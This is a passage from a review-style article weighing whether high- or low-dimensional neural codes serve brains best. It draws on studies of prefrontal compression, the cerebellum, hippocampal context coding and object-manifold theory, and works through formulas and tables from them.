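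The rise in participation ratio towards cognitive areas also fits poorly with a later account of the cortex by Miller, who helped to formulate the case for high dimensionality, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett and Miller (2026) describe an anatomical gradient that reduces the dimensionality of signals as they travel from primary sensory areas to areas that combine the senses, losing detail that the brain must later infer.

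The two accounts concern different sets of patterns. Barrett and Miller discuss the detail in incoming signals, while Posani and colleagues measured average responses to 16 combinations of four variables. A region could discard most of the detail in an image and still mix the few remaining variables in many nonlinear ways. Fusi and colleagues had already proposed in 2016 that the brain should remove what is irrelevant and then expand what remains. For example, an animal judging which of two sounds is louder needs only the difference between their intensities, so a readout learns more reliably from a few examples if the brain first reduces the two signals to that difference. They also accept that for a task with a single relevant variable, the best representation encodes that variable alone.

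## The case that fewer dimensions are better

The opposing view is that a good representation keeps only what the task needs, which usually leaves few dimensions. Wójcik and colleagues describe this as the traditional account of the prefrontal cortex, in which neurons adapt their tuning to whatever is currently relevant. They found that monkeys' prefrontal activity became lower-dimensional with training.

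Discarding information can make learning faster. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* describes the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of features that define them. Ten features with two values each produce 1,024 situations, so an animal that learns the best action for each one separately will learn slowly. If only one feature matters and the animal represents only that feature, it has two situations to learn about.

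Discarding information can also make behaviour more reliable. *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether a picture shows a dog. If the representation leaves out the dog's colour and the background, changes in either cannot affect the answer.

### Minimal sufficient representations

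Information theory gives a precise meaning to "what the task needs". The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let X be the stimulus, Y the correct answer and Z the representation.

- Z is *sufficient* if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which means that it holds as much information about the answer as the stimulus does.
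- Z is *minimal* if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(Z;X), the information it holds about the stimulus.

Suppose eight insects differ in their legs, antennae and mandibles, each of which comes in two versions. If all eight are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a rule divides them into two classes of four, identifying an insect's class takes 1 bit. The table compares three such rules. The first depends on the legs alone, and the second is an XOR of antennae and mandibles. The third depends on all three features, because changing any one of them always changes the class.

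| What the representation keeps | Bits about the insect | Bits about the legs rule | Bits about the XOR rule | Bits about the three-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Antennae and mandibles | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Legs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer to the XOR rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer to the three-feature rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A representation that keeps all three features is sufficient for every rule, but it isn't minimal for any of them. The minimal sufficient representation for a rule always holds 1 bit, the answer, even when computing that answer requires all three features. It holds no information about the other two rules.

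Discarding information limits dimensionality. Without noise, a representation that keeps only the answer to a two-way question has two patterns, and two points span one dimension. But low dimensionality alone does not prove that a brain area has discarded information, because the patterns for eight insects can lie along a single line and still all be distinct.

### People learning to classify insects

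Mack, Preston and Love (2020), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning*, tested the idea with insects and rules of this kind. During fMRI scans, twenty-three adults sorted pictures of the eight insects into two classes, such as insects that prefer warm climates and insects that prefer cold ones. They knew which features varied but had to discover each rule from feedback. They practised each rule for four blocks of 32 trials, seeing every insect four times per block. The pictures were the same for every rule, so they could not explain differences in brain activity between the rules.

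The researchers took the activity patterns from the 32 trials of a block, within a small sphere of up to 257 voxels, and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance:

compression = 1 − (components at 90%) / 32

A count of 8 components gives a compression of 0.75, and a count of 16 gives 0.5. The researchers repeated this calculation across the whole brain, looking for places where simpler rules came to produce more compression as learning progressed. They found only one, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low near the midline at the front of the brain. Average activity there did not follow the same pattern.

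This region's dimensionality followed the order of the rules, but the values were not one, two and three. The published coefficients imply roughly ten components per block, many of which presumably reflect variation between trials. They also imply that, from the first block to the last, compression for the one-feature rule rose by about 0.08 relative to the three-feature rule, a shift of two or three components out of 32.

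Mack and colleagues then asked whether compression was related to attention. They fitted SUSTAIN, a model of category learning, to each person's choices. The model compares each stimulus with stored clusters of earlier stimuli and gradually gives more weight to the features that predict the class. The researchers converted these weights into a selectivity score, which is 0 when all three features have equal weight and 1 when one feature has all the weight. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a score of about 0.42.

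Higher compression in the ventromedial region predicted more selective attention, even after the researchers controlled for rule, block, learning order and participants' accuracy. They report that the link also held for the one-feature and XOR rules alone, but the published figures for that analysis conflict. The estimate is 0.210 with P = 0.0005, but the 95% interval (−0.082 to 0.368) includes zero. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because a lower limit of +0.082 would fit both the estimate and the P value.

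A later model provides a reason why the brain might compress in this way. Luo, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning*, joined a category learner, which represents the hippocampus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, to a visual network that takes the insect pictures as input. The visual network is penalized for the attention it gives to each feature detector, so it supplies little beyond what the category learner needs. The category learner came to attend to one, two or three features, depending on the rule. When the researchers trained both parts together only to reduce errors, learning became unstable and no longer resembled human learning. But the category learner is an extension of SUSTAIN, so this isn't independent support for the link that Mack and colleagues found.

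### Objections to the compression result

The journal's reviewers admired the design but questioned what the measure showed, partly because everyone learned the three-feature rule first. Its lower compression could therefore have reflected unfamiliarity or noise. Mack and colleagues repeated the whole-brain search using only the other two rules, whose order varied between participants. They found a very similar ventromedial region and no others.

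Another objection was that the analysis was circular. The researchers chose the region because it showed the effect, so they probably overestimated the size of the effect there. Mack and colleagues agree that their figures for the region illustrate the finding and don't test it independently. The objection applies less to the comparison with attention, because the attention scores come from people's choices. After the revisions, one reviewer still found the method hard to interpret and thought some circularity remained.

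It was hard to tell whether fewer components meant that the brain had filtered out irrelevant features, because noise raises the count and a region that responds the same way to everything can lower it. Mack and colleagues therefore examined the loadings, the positions of the trials along each component. For each component, they took the difference between the two classes' average loadings and weighted it by the variance the component explained, then added up the results. The total would be zero if both classes had the same average loadings. It rose with learning, most of all for the one-feature rule.

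This analysis shows that the components separated the classes, but the irrelevant features may still have been present. A strong class signal can reduce the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance without weakening anything else. For example, ten directions of equal variance need nine components. Adding an eleventh with three times their combined variance leaves the original ten unchanged but lowers the number to seven.

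One reviewer suggested a more direct test, training a classifier to identify individual insects from the brain activity. If irrelevant features fade from that activity, the classifier should be less accurate under the simpler rules. Mack and colleagues responded with the loading analysis instead.

The result also differs from what strict minimality predicts. The answer is worth 1 bit under all three rules, so a region that held only the answer should end up equally compressed for each. The ventromedial region may instead hold the features the brain uses to work out the answer, or hold the answer more weakly when the rule is harder. Mack and colleagues also accept that the region might reflect learning elsewhere, for example in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

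### From prefrontal to premotor cortex

Kleinman and colleagues looked for discarded information more directly, by comparing two brain areas during the same task. Monkeys saw a grid of red and green squares between a red target and a green one, and had to touch the target that matched the grid's more common colour. The targets swapped sides at random, so the correct reach direction depended on both the grid's main colour and the target layout, which makes the task another XOR. Once the monkey has decided, a minimal sufficient representation needs only the reach direction.

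The researchers recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and from the dorsal premotor cortex, which lies behind it and helps prepare movements. They trained classifiers to decode each variable on single trials, where chance accuracy was 50%. They then estimated the information in bits from the sessions where decoding beat chance.

| Variable | Accuracy, prefrontal | Accuracy, premotor | Bits, prefrontal | Bits, premotor |
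|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of reach | 86% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Target layout | 59% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Colour chosen | 57% | 51% | 0.06 | 0.005 |

The prefrontal and premotor cortex held similar amounts of information about direction, but the premotor cortex held almost none about layout or colour. Average prefrontal activity followed four separate paths, one for each combination of colour and direction, while premotor activity mainly followed two. At any moment, four paths give four points, which can span three dimensions, while two points can span only one. The prefrontal signals for colour and layout were weak, although each session captured at most 49 units (single neurons or small clusters). All the prefrontal recordings came from one monkey.

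To see how the loss might occur, the researchers trained an artificial network with three areas of 100 units each. They rewarded it for correct decisions but did not require it to resemble the brain. A readout of the first area identified colour correctly 93% of the time, but a readout of the third did so only 51% of the time, even though direction could be read from both.

In the network's first area, the activity that signalled direction pointed along the axis that the connections to the second area transmitted most strongly. The activity that signalled colour was no better aligned with those connections than a random pattern would be, so little of it got through, even though the network did not actively suppress colour. Connections within the first area amplified colour, so the network could use it to work out the direction before most of the colour information disappeared.

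These simulations also weaken the claim that good performance requires discarding information, since a network with a single area solved the task while retaining colour and layout. Kleinman and colleagues tested whether minimal representations had a benefit by perturbing the weights of the final readout. Some networks with little colour information withstood the perturbations better than networks with more, but among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, there was no clear trend between colour information and robustness.

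Kleinman and colleagues contrast their account with the InfoMax principle, under which each area keeps as much information about its inputs as possible. That would give the brain redundancy and let every area serve many tasks. Fusi and colleagues make a similar argument for prefrontal cortex. The premotor results are evidence against InfoMax in that area, but the prefrontal results are easier to reconcile with it.

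One reviewer objected that Kleinman and colleagues used the information bottleneck, the formal method for finding minimal sufficient representations, only to motivate their work and not to train the network. The reviewer also noted that neuroscientists already knew that motor areas lose sensory information. Another reviewer pointed out that the first area of any such network will contain stimulus information because it receives the stimulus as input. The editors of *eLife* judged the evidence for the bottleneck interpretation incomplete, but the measured difference between the two areas does not depend on that interpretation.

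### The best code in the cerebellum

David Marr and James Albus's classical theory of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, supports the case for high dimensionality. In cats, about 7,000 input fibres supply the roughly 200,000 granule cells that connect to a single Purkinje cell, which acts as a readout. According to the theory, granule cells respond to combinations of inputs, and only a few are active at a time. This spreads the inputs over many dimensions and lets the Purkinje cell learn arbitrary associations. Several recent studies, however, have found that many granule cells are active at once during movement.

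In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to the kind of task. In their model, a firing threshold sets the average fraction of granule cells that are active. When fewer cells are active, two inputs activate fewer of the same cells, and the participation ratio rises. The researchers varied this fraction and measured how well a linear readout performed on inputs it had not been trained on.

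The best codes for sorting random patterns into two arbitrary categories had less than 10% of the cells active. Denser and lower-dimensional codes did better when the output had to change smoothly with the input, and the smoother the function, the denser the best code. The effect was strongest when there were few training examples.

The explanation comes from splitting a task into components that vary slowly or quickly with the input, much as a sound can be split into low and high frequencies. If c is the amount of a component in the task and λ is the strength with which the code represents it, the expected error is:

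error = C₁ × the sum, over all components, of (c / (C₂ + λ))²

C₁ and C₂ are the same for every component. Suppose that a dense code has strengths of 0.9 for a slow component and 0.1 for a fast one, while a sparse code has 0.5 for both. For simplicity, suppose also that C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 0.1 for both codes. If the task contains only the slow component, with c = 1, the error is (1/1)² = 1 for the dense code and (1/0.6)² = 2.8 for the sparse one. If it contains only the fast component, the errors are 25 and 2.8. The sparse code has more dimensions because it spreads its strength more evenly, but it does worse on the slow task because half its strength goes to a component that the task doesn't contain.

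The same pattern appeared in models of particular circuits. A dense code worked best for predicting where a two-jointed arm would be a fifth of a second later. The model that learned which odours are good or bad for a fruit fly worked best with fewer than 10% of cells active, which agrees with the 5–10% that respond to odours in real flies. In the model of weakly electric fish, which learn to cancel the signals they generate themselves, performance levelled off at fairly dense codes, close to the density the researchers inferred from the biology.

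Xie and colleagues conclude that how well a circuit learns depends on whether the functions it learns most easily are the ones the task requires, not on dimensionality alone. Their results do not imply that the cerebellum has too many granule cells, because with enough training examples, adding cells helped even when the inputs had only three underlying variables.

The cited experiments support only the theory's claim that sparse activity can be beneficial. Disrupting inhibition in the fly's circuit makes more cells respond and impairs odour discrimination. Blocking inhibition of granule cells in mice likewise makes their activity denser and impairs learning to blink in response to a signal. The theory also predicts that making activity sparser should impair smooth movement. Confirming that prediction would be better evidence that lower dimensionality can help.

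### Animals that switch between rules

The view that fewer dimensions are better is hardest to defend for animals that must switch among several rules. A minimal representation for one rule may contain none of the information needed for the next, and no later brain area can recover information missing from its inputs. In the experiment by Mack and colleagues, the XOR rule used the two features that were irrelevant to the one-feature rule. Some part of the brain must have kept representing all three features, even if the ventromedial region did not.

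The rat orbitofrontal cortex, part of which overlaps with the ventromedial region in humans, seems to both discard and keep information. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning of a conflicting schema* describes rats that learned a rule about whether odours matched. Their neural activity came to group trials by whether the odours matched rather than by which odour was present, as expected if the brain discards irrelevant detail. But the representation of this rule persisted when the rats later learned a conflicting one, and it helped them learn it. A representation that kept only what the new rule required would have lost this advantage.

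One solution is to weaken a feature only while it is irrelevant. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports this pattern in people performing a task where the relevant feature depended on the context. In frontal and parietal areas, fMRI patterns varied less with whichever feature was irrelevant at the time. If a different feature matters in each of two contexts, activity could be nearly one-dimensional within each context but would span at least two dimensions across both.

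A feature can also remain readable after it shrinks. If the differences in activity that signal a feature shrink to a tenth of their size, their variance falls to a hundredth of what it was, and they may no longer affect the number of components needed to explain 90% of the total variance. A linear readout can still use these differences if there is little noise in the same direction.

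## The case that the task decides which dimensionality is best

On a third view, neither high nor low dimensionality is better in general, because tasks make two conflicting demands. An animal may have to respond differently to similar situations, which is easier when the situations evoke very different patterns of neural activity. It may also have to apply what it learned in one situation to another, which is easier when the patterns are alike. *The dimensionality of neural representations for control* (Badre, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) applies this trade-off to cognitive control, the ability to respond to the same input in different ways depending on one's goals.

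### Shared and separate pathways

One of their illustrations uses colour words printed in coloured ink. A person may have to report either the word or the ink colour, by speaking or by pressing a button. In a low-dimensional code, a single pattern stands for "red" whether it comes from the word or the ink, and that pattern connects to both the spoken and button-press responses. If the person must now respond to spoken words as well, they only have to link the sound of "red" to that pattern to make both responses available.

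The drawback appears when the person does two tasks at once. Suppose they name the ink color aloud while pressing a button for the word, and the word "blue" appears in red ink. The patterns for red and blue are both active, and both reach the voice and the hand. A high-dimensional code avoids this interference by using a separate pattern for each pairing of input and response. But a new input such as speech then needs a new pathway for every response.

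Badre and colleagues therefore expect high dimensionality to help when people switch between rules they already know, and low dimensionality to help in new settings that resemble old ones. They acknowledged in 2020 that this was largely untested. They knew of no evidence that high-dimensional codes made people more flexible or reduced interference, and one result suggested the opposite. In scalp recordings of electrical activity, a signal that combined rule, stimulus and response best predicted performance on a trial. But when that signal was strong, people found it harder to switch on the next trial, especially if the two trials shared some features.

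### Monkeys that inferred a hidden context

Dimensionality is a continuum, so a code between the high and low extremes might meet both demands. Bernardi and colleagues looked for such a code in two monkeys that responded to four abstract images by holding down a button or releasing it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink, while correct responses to the other two only avoided a time-out. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for every image, and one rewarded image swapped outcomes with one unrewarded image. In the trials the researchers analysed, nothing on the screen showed which of the two sets of rules, or contexts, applied, so the monkeys had to keep track of it themselves.

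The monkeys' behaviour suggests that they did keep track. They usually got the first image after a switch wrong, because they were still following the old rules. They then did better than chance on the remaining images, even though they had not yet seen those images under the new rules.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action. If the brain coded only these three variables, each along its own axis, the eight activity patterns would sit at the corners of a box. All three variables would then be abstract, but a flat boundary could make only 7 of the 35 splits without error: the three that correspond to the variables and four that group one corner with its three neighbours. If the patterns instead sat at random positions in enough dimensions, a flat boundary could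 make all 35 splits, but it would not generalise.

The team recorded 1,378 neurons in all from the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They first analysed the 900 milliseconds around the appearance of each image, when activity still reflected the previous trial. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas. Action was abstract only in the two prefrontal areas, although a readout could also decode it from the hippocampus.

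Shattering dimensionality at that time was 70% in the hippocampus and about 75% in the prefrontal areas, against a chance level of 50%. Bernardi and colleagues tested whether a box could produce these values by running 100 simulations for each area, with the box's side lengths adjusted to match the generalisation they had observed. Every simulated box had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings. The neural code was therefore more like a distorted box, the eight-point equivalent of the square of coloured shapes with one corner lifted out of the plane.

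Once the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 88% in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a readout trained on all the conditions could still identify the context with about 90% accuracy, but one trained on some conditions and tested on others fell to chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the monkey has to combine image and context nonlinearly to choose an action, which would disrupt the earlier arrangement. The decision happened too quickly for them to measure the geometry at that moment.

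Bernardi and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce such a code. They trained an artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. In the network's second hidden layer, those two splits were the only ones of the 35 that generalised better than chance, yet shattering dimensionality was 96%. Fusi's group later extended the idea to networks that learn many tasks at once, in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*.

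### What happened on error trials

If the arrangement of the points matters for behaviour, it should differ when the monkeys make mistakes. The table shows how far two measures of context, taken before the image appeared, fell on error trials. The ± figures are standard deviations from resampling the trials.

| Area | Fall in generalisation across conditions | Fall in ordinary decoding accuracy |
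|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 10.7 ± 3.8 points | 6.9 ± 10.8 points |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 6.9 ± 3.0 points | 6.3 ± 9.0 points |
| Anterior cingulate | 6.5 ± 3.1 points | 5.3 ± 9.8 points |

The fall in generalisation was statistically significant in every area, but the fall in ordinary decoding was not significant in any. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that performance is related to the geometry of the context signal but not to its presence. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker, because in the two prefrontal areas the estimated falls in the two measures are almost the same size and differ mainly in precision. The monkeys may simply have had a poorer grasp of the context before a mistake, which would lower both measures.

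This result complements the 2013 experiment in which monkeys remembered two objects. Errors in that experiment came with weaker nonlinear responses and fewer available groupings, while errors here came with a code for context that generalised less well. Both results fit the view that each task makes its own demands, since the first task depended on particular combinations of objects and the second on a context shared by many trials. But the monkeys in the second experiment had mastered the task before recording began and met no new conditions, so the experiment measured how well the readout generalised, not how well the monkeys did. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a monkey could in principle have made the same inferences by memorising every possible sequence of trials, without any abstract code for context.

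The arrangement of axes can matter even when their number stays the same. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* describes recordings from five reward-related areas of the cortex during choices between an offer on the left and one on the right. If the brain coded the value of both offers along the same axis, it could not tell which offer was the good one. With perpendicular axes, a readout trained to judge value on the left would be useless on the right. The recorded axes were at an intermediate angle, which allows the brain to tell the offers apart and still use the same readout for both. This code and the perpendicular one both span two dimensions, so counting dimensions would not distinguish them. Choices were more accurate in sessions where the two axes were closer to perpendicular.

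### Why extra dimensions can help or hurt

A short calculation shows how the same increase in dimensionality can improve or ruin a readout. Suppose an animal must distinguish two classes of situation. Their average activity patterns lie a distance Δ apart along one axis, and noise with standard deviation σ scatters individual trials along each of D axes. The readout averages m training trials from each class and assigns a new trial to the class with the nearer average. The readout is linear, and its weights are the difference between the two averages.

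discriminability ≈ (Δ²/2) / (σ × √(Δ² + 2Dσ²/m))

A discriminability of 0 means 50% accuracy, 1 means 84% and 2 means 98%. The numerator is how far an average trial falls on the correct side of the boundary. The denominator is the noise in the readout's output, which is σ times the length of the list of weights. The term 2Dσ²/m comes from errors in the weights. Each class average is off by a variance of σ²/m along every axis, so the difference between two averages is off by 2σ²/m, and these errors add up over D axes. (The formula ignores a smaller error in locating the midpoint between the averages.)

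The table uses a separation of Δ = 2 and m = 5 training trials per class. In one column, every axis has a noise variance of 1, so the total noise variance grows with the number of axes. In the other, the total noise variance stays at 4, divided equally among the axes.

| Dimensions | Accuracy with noise variance of 1 on every axis | Accuracy with total noise variance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 66% |
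| 10 | 76% | 91% |
| 100 | 62% | nearly 100% |

When each axis has its own noise, 99 of the 100 axes carry no information about the class. The readout still gives them some weight because five trials per class are too few to show that they are useless. Training on 500 trials per class instead of 5 returns accuracy at 100 dimensions to 83%, because the errors in the weights depend on the number of dimensions divided by the number of trials per class (D/m).

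When the total noise is fixed, the total error in the readout weights is the same for any number of axes. But spreading the noise over 100 axes reduces its variance along the line between the two classes from 4 to 0.04. The readout depends mainly on position along that line, so most of the noise no longer affects it.

At 100 dimensions, the cloud of trials within each class has a participation ratio of 100 in both columns, but accuracy is 62% in one and nearly perfect in the other. In a third case, the new axes can carry both noise and information about the class. With a separation of 2 and a noise variance of 1 on every axis, ten axes raise accuracy from 83% to 99.9%.

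### Learning new objects from a few examples

Two theories of object recognition show this pattern, with higher dimensionality helping in one and hurting in the other. Both concern an object's manifold, the set of activity patterns the object evokes as its position, size and lighting vary. Dimensionality here means the spread within one object's manifold, whereas Fusi, Bernardi and their colleagues measured the spread of average responses across conditions.

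Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, asked how well a readout can learn a new object from a handful of pictures. Their example is telling a coati from a numbat, two mammals that few people know. The readout is the same as in the calculation above, with the average of m pictures representing each animal. The signal-to-noise ratio for pictures of animal a, when the alternative is animal b, is mainly:

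signal-to-noise ratio = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(m × D_a) + O_b/m + O_a)

- S is the squared distance between the centres of the two manifolds, divided by R_a².
- R_a and R_b are the overall sizes of the manifolds. If b is larger than a, the readout favours a.
- D_a is the participation ratio of a's manifold.
- O_a and O_b measure how much each manifold spreads along the line between the two centres.

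The ratio converts to accuracy in the same way discriminability does. If the manifolds are equal in size and do not spread along the line between their centres, the formula simplifies to ½ × S × √(m × D_a). Quadrupling the number of dimensions while S stays the same then doubles the ratio, as does quadrupling the number of pictures. But S is a distance relative to the manifold's overall size, so raising D_a at the same S means spreading a fixed amount of variation over more directions. The fixed-noise column of the table covers this case, in which extra dimensions help.

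The formula predicted errors well in tests on real representations. Sorscher and colleagues took a network that had learned to name 1,000 kinds of object, froze it, and trained readouts to tell apart pairs of kinds from a different set of 1,000. Average accuracy was 92.0% after one picture of each kind and 98.6% after five. Readouts trained on recordings of 168 neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, reached 84% accuracy on 64 synthetic objects after five pictures of each. The manifolds had about 35 dimensions in the network and about 12 in the macaques.

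High dimensionality is only one way to achieve a high signal-to-noise ratio, and the human brain seems to rely on another. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the theory to a large set of fMRI scans. Some visual areas supported much more accurate readouts than others because of differences in the distance between the centres of the manifolds, whereas in artificial networks most of the improvement from layer to layer came from dimensionality.

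### Storing many familiar objects

The other theory concerns objects that an animal already knows well. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) asked how many objects N neurons can represent if a linear readout must be able to sort them into two arbitrary groups. The readout has to put every point of each object's manifold on the correct side of its boundary, so that a dog is sorted into the same group from any angle. The capacity is the largest number of objects per neuron for which such a readout usually exists.

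If each object evoked a single fixed pattern, the capacity would be 2, which follows from Cover's formula. For manifolds with many dimensions that are not very small, it is approximately:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is a manifold's radius divided by the distance from its centre to the origin. A thousand neurons could separate 2,000 objects represented as single points, but only about 40 represented as manifolds with R = 1 and 50 dimensions, and about 20 if the manifolds have 100 dimensions.

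When an object's manifold is very large, a readout gives the same answer for every point on it only if the readout's weights are perpendicular to all D directions in which the manifold extends. Each object therefore removes D of the N directions in which the weights could point, and the readout runs out of directions as the number of objects approaches N/D.

The two theories make different predictions about dimensionality because they use different measures of readout performance. On a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, a typical surface point is only about 0.1 from the centre along any given direction, but the most extreme point is 1 away. As dimensions are added, the typical point moves closer to the centre along that direction, which affects the average accuracy measured by the few-shot theory, whereas capacity depends on the extreme points, whose distance doesn't change.

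Extra dimensions worsen both capacity and the results in the table's per-axis noise column, but for different reasons. The results in the table worsen because the readout has too few training trials, so more trials would fix the problem. Capacity limits any linear readout, even one trained on every view of every object.

The two versions of D are also calculated differently. For capacity, Chung and colleagues use only the points that determine the boundary's position, and the result depends on the manifold's size. One of their examples is an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. Its dimension is about 14 when the ellipsoid is small, which matches the participation ratio. As the ellipsoid grows, its dimension approaches 200 although its shape stays the same, because even the short axes become long enough to constrain the boundary.

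Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give both formulas and note that dimensionality has opposite effects in them. A visual system that must recognise thousands of familiar objects and also learn new ones quickly cannot maximise both abilities by changing dimensionality alone. It can improve both by shrinking its manifolds relative to the distances between them. Sorscher and colleagues leave open how real circuits settle the trade-off.

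### The best code for a given amount of experience

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, worked out which code is best when an animal must learn many tasks about the same underlying variables. In their model, each task divides the possible situations into two classes according to a weighted sum of these variables. A linear readout learns each task from a limited number of examples, and the researchers calculate its average error over all such tasks.

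Four properties of the code determine the error. The participation ratio and the overall strength with which the neurons respond to the variables matter less as examples accumulate. However many examples there are, the error still depends on how well the code keeps the variables on separate axes of equal strength and how well it keeps noise off those axes.

The best code always gives each variable its own perpendicular direction, but the strength of each direction depends on the number of examples. Variables that vary little have less influence on the correct answers, on average. The best code shrinks these variables when there are few examples and expands them when there are many, so its participation ratio rises with the number of examples.

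This result is compatible with the few-shot theory, in which high dimensionality helps most when examples are scarce. Wakhloo and colleagues agree that higher dimensionality reduces error if all else is equal. In their model, though, a code can gain dimensions only if more of its variance goes to the less informative variables, and a readout with few examples cannot learn which of those variables matter. When examples are scarce, the best code therefore has fewer dimensions and a stronger signal from the informative variables.

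### Whether brains match dimensionality to the task

If the task decides which dimensionality is best, the brain's codes should change when the task does. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* reports such a change in two fMRI experiments in which people held a stimulus in mind and categorised it. When they had only one categorisation rule, the frontal cortex carried less detail about the stimulus late in the delay, and its activity revealed the category more clearly. The trade-off predicts this result, but the comparison is between separate experiments that may have differed in other ways.

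Direct interference with the brain offers stronger evidence that dimensionality and generalisation are linked. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity while the animal prepared to move, and a readout trained on some movement targets then generalised less well to others. As with the coloured shapes, patterns that bend too far out of a plane span more dimensions, but a readout trained on some of them may fail on the rest. The extra dimensions in this experiment probably reflect a loss of structure, so the result doesn't show what a brain gains when it expands dimensionality by itself.

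The view can also explain almost any result after the fact. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* found low-dimensional codes in people, whereas earlier recordings from monkeys had shown high-dimensional ones. It proposes that the codes differed because the monkeys were remembering a small set of unrelated images, which left them little to generalise, while the people were judging many images that varied along the same few features. That is plausible, but nobody had measured how much generalisation each task required and used that to predict the dimensionality.

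Wakhloo and colleagues predict that task-related neural activity will become higher-dimensional as an animal learns tasks with a complex underlying structure. Wójcik and colleagues saw prefrontal dimensionality fall as monkeys learned an XOR rule, and they say it is still unclear when the prefrontal cortex uses a high-dimensional code and when it uses a low-dimensional one. Their monkeys learned one rule rather than many tasks, so the result neither supports nor refutes the prediction.

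## The case that a dimensionality figure says little by itself

Proponents of the three views so far agree that dimensionality is informative but disagree about which value is best. Sceptics doubt that any single value reveals much about what a circuit does. Perich warns against relying on any single definition of dimensionality. He takes no side on whether activity in any particular brain area is high- or low-dimensional, and fears that debates over this question distract neuroscientists from the processes they hope to understand.

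Perich illustrates the difference between intrinsic and embedding dimensionality with an article printed on a sheet of paper and folded into an origami crane. Principal component analysis would recover the crane's shape, but only a method that unfolds the paper would make the text readable. He applies the same reasoning to an imagined recording of 1,000 neurons in which an analyst needs 900 principal components to reconstruct the activity related to behaviour. That number would be worth knowing, but a much simpler structure could still lie within those 900 dimensions, as the torus does in the grid cell recordings.

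Even under a single definition, different shapes can have the same dimensionality. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues give the example of two populations, one with variances of 7, 7 and 1 along three axes and the other with variances of 9, 3 and 3. Both have a participation ratio of 225/99, or about 2.27. But the first forms a flattened disc and the second an elongated cloud, and a 90% threshold would give two components for the first and three for the second. The variances also don't show what each axis encodes. If a colour signal and noise of equal variance swapped axes, every measure based on variances would stay the same.

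### The limit set by the task

Measured dimensionality may be low because the experiment is simple, rather than because the brain is. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) expressed this possibility as a mathematical bound and tested it on two monkeys reaching for targets in eight directions.

The bound depends on how smoothly activity changes. During a reach of duration T, the average activity traces a path through activity space. The activity needs a time τ, the autocorrelation time, to change appreciably, so the path can turn in a new direction only a limited number of times. Gao and colleagues proved that the participation ratio for a single reach is at most √(2/π) × T/τ. For one monkey, T was 600 milliseconds and τ was 126 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 3.8.

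The same argument applies to the direction of the reach. The possible directions cover a circle of 2π radians, and this monkey's activity changed appreciably only between directions about Δ = 1.82 radians (104 degrees) apart. That allows at most 2.75 dimensions. Multiplying the two limits gives what Gao and colleagues call the *neural task complexity*:

neural task complexity = (√(2/π) × T/τ) × (√(2/π) × 2π/Δ) = 4T / (τ × Δ)

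The participation ratio cannot exceed this value or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

In both monkeys, the task limited dimensionality far more than the number of neurons did. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the macaque motor cortex could not raise the first monkey's dimensionality above 10.5. To test this, Gao and colleagues dropped up to two-thirds of the first monkey's neurons from the analysis, which had little effect on dimensionality, whereas analysing shorter stretches of the reach lowered it.

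They conclude that motor cortex activity is as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allow. That is a generous reading, since the measured values are 68% and 53% of the bound. The bound also uses τ and Δ from the neural recordings, so it depends on the circuit as well as the task. It is safer to conclude that a dimensionality of seven in a recording of 109 neurons does not show that the motor cortex is simple.

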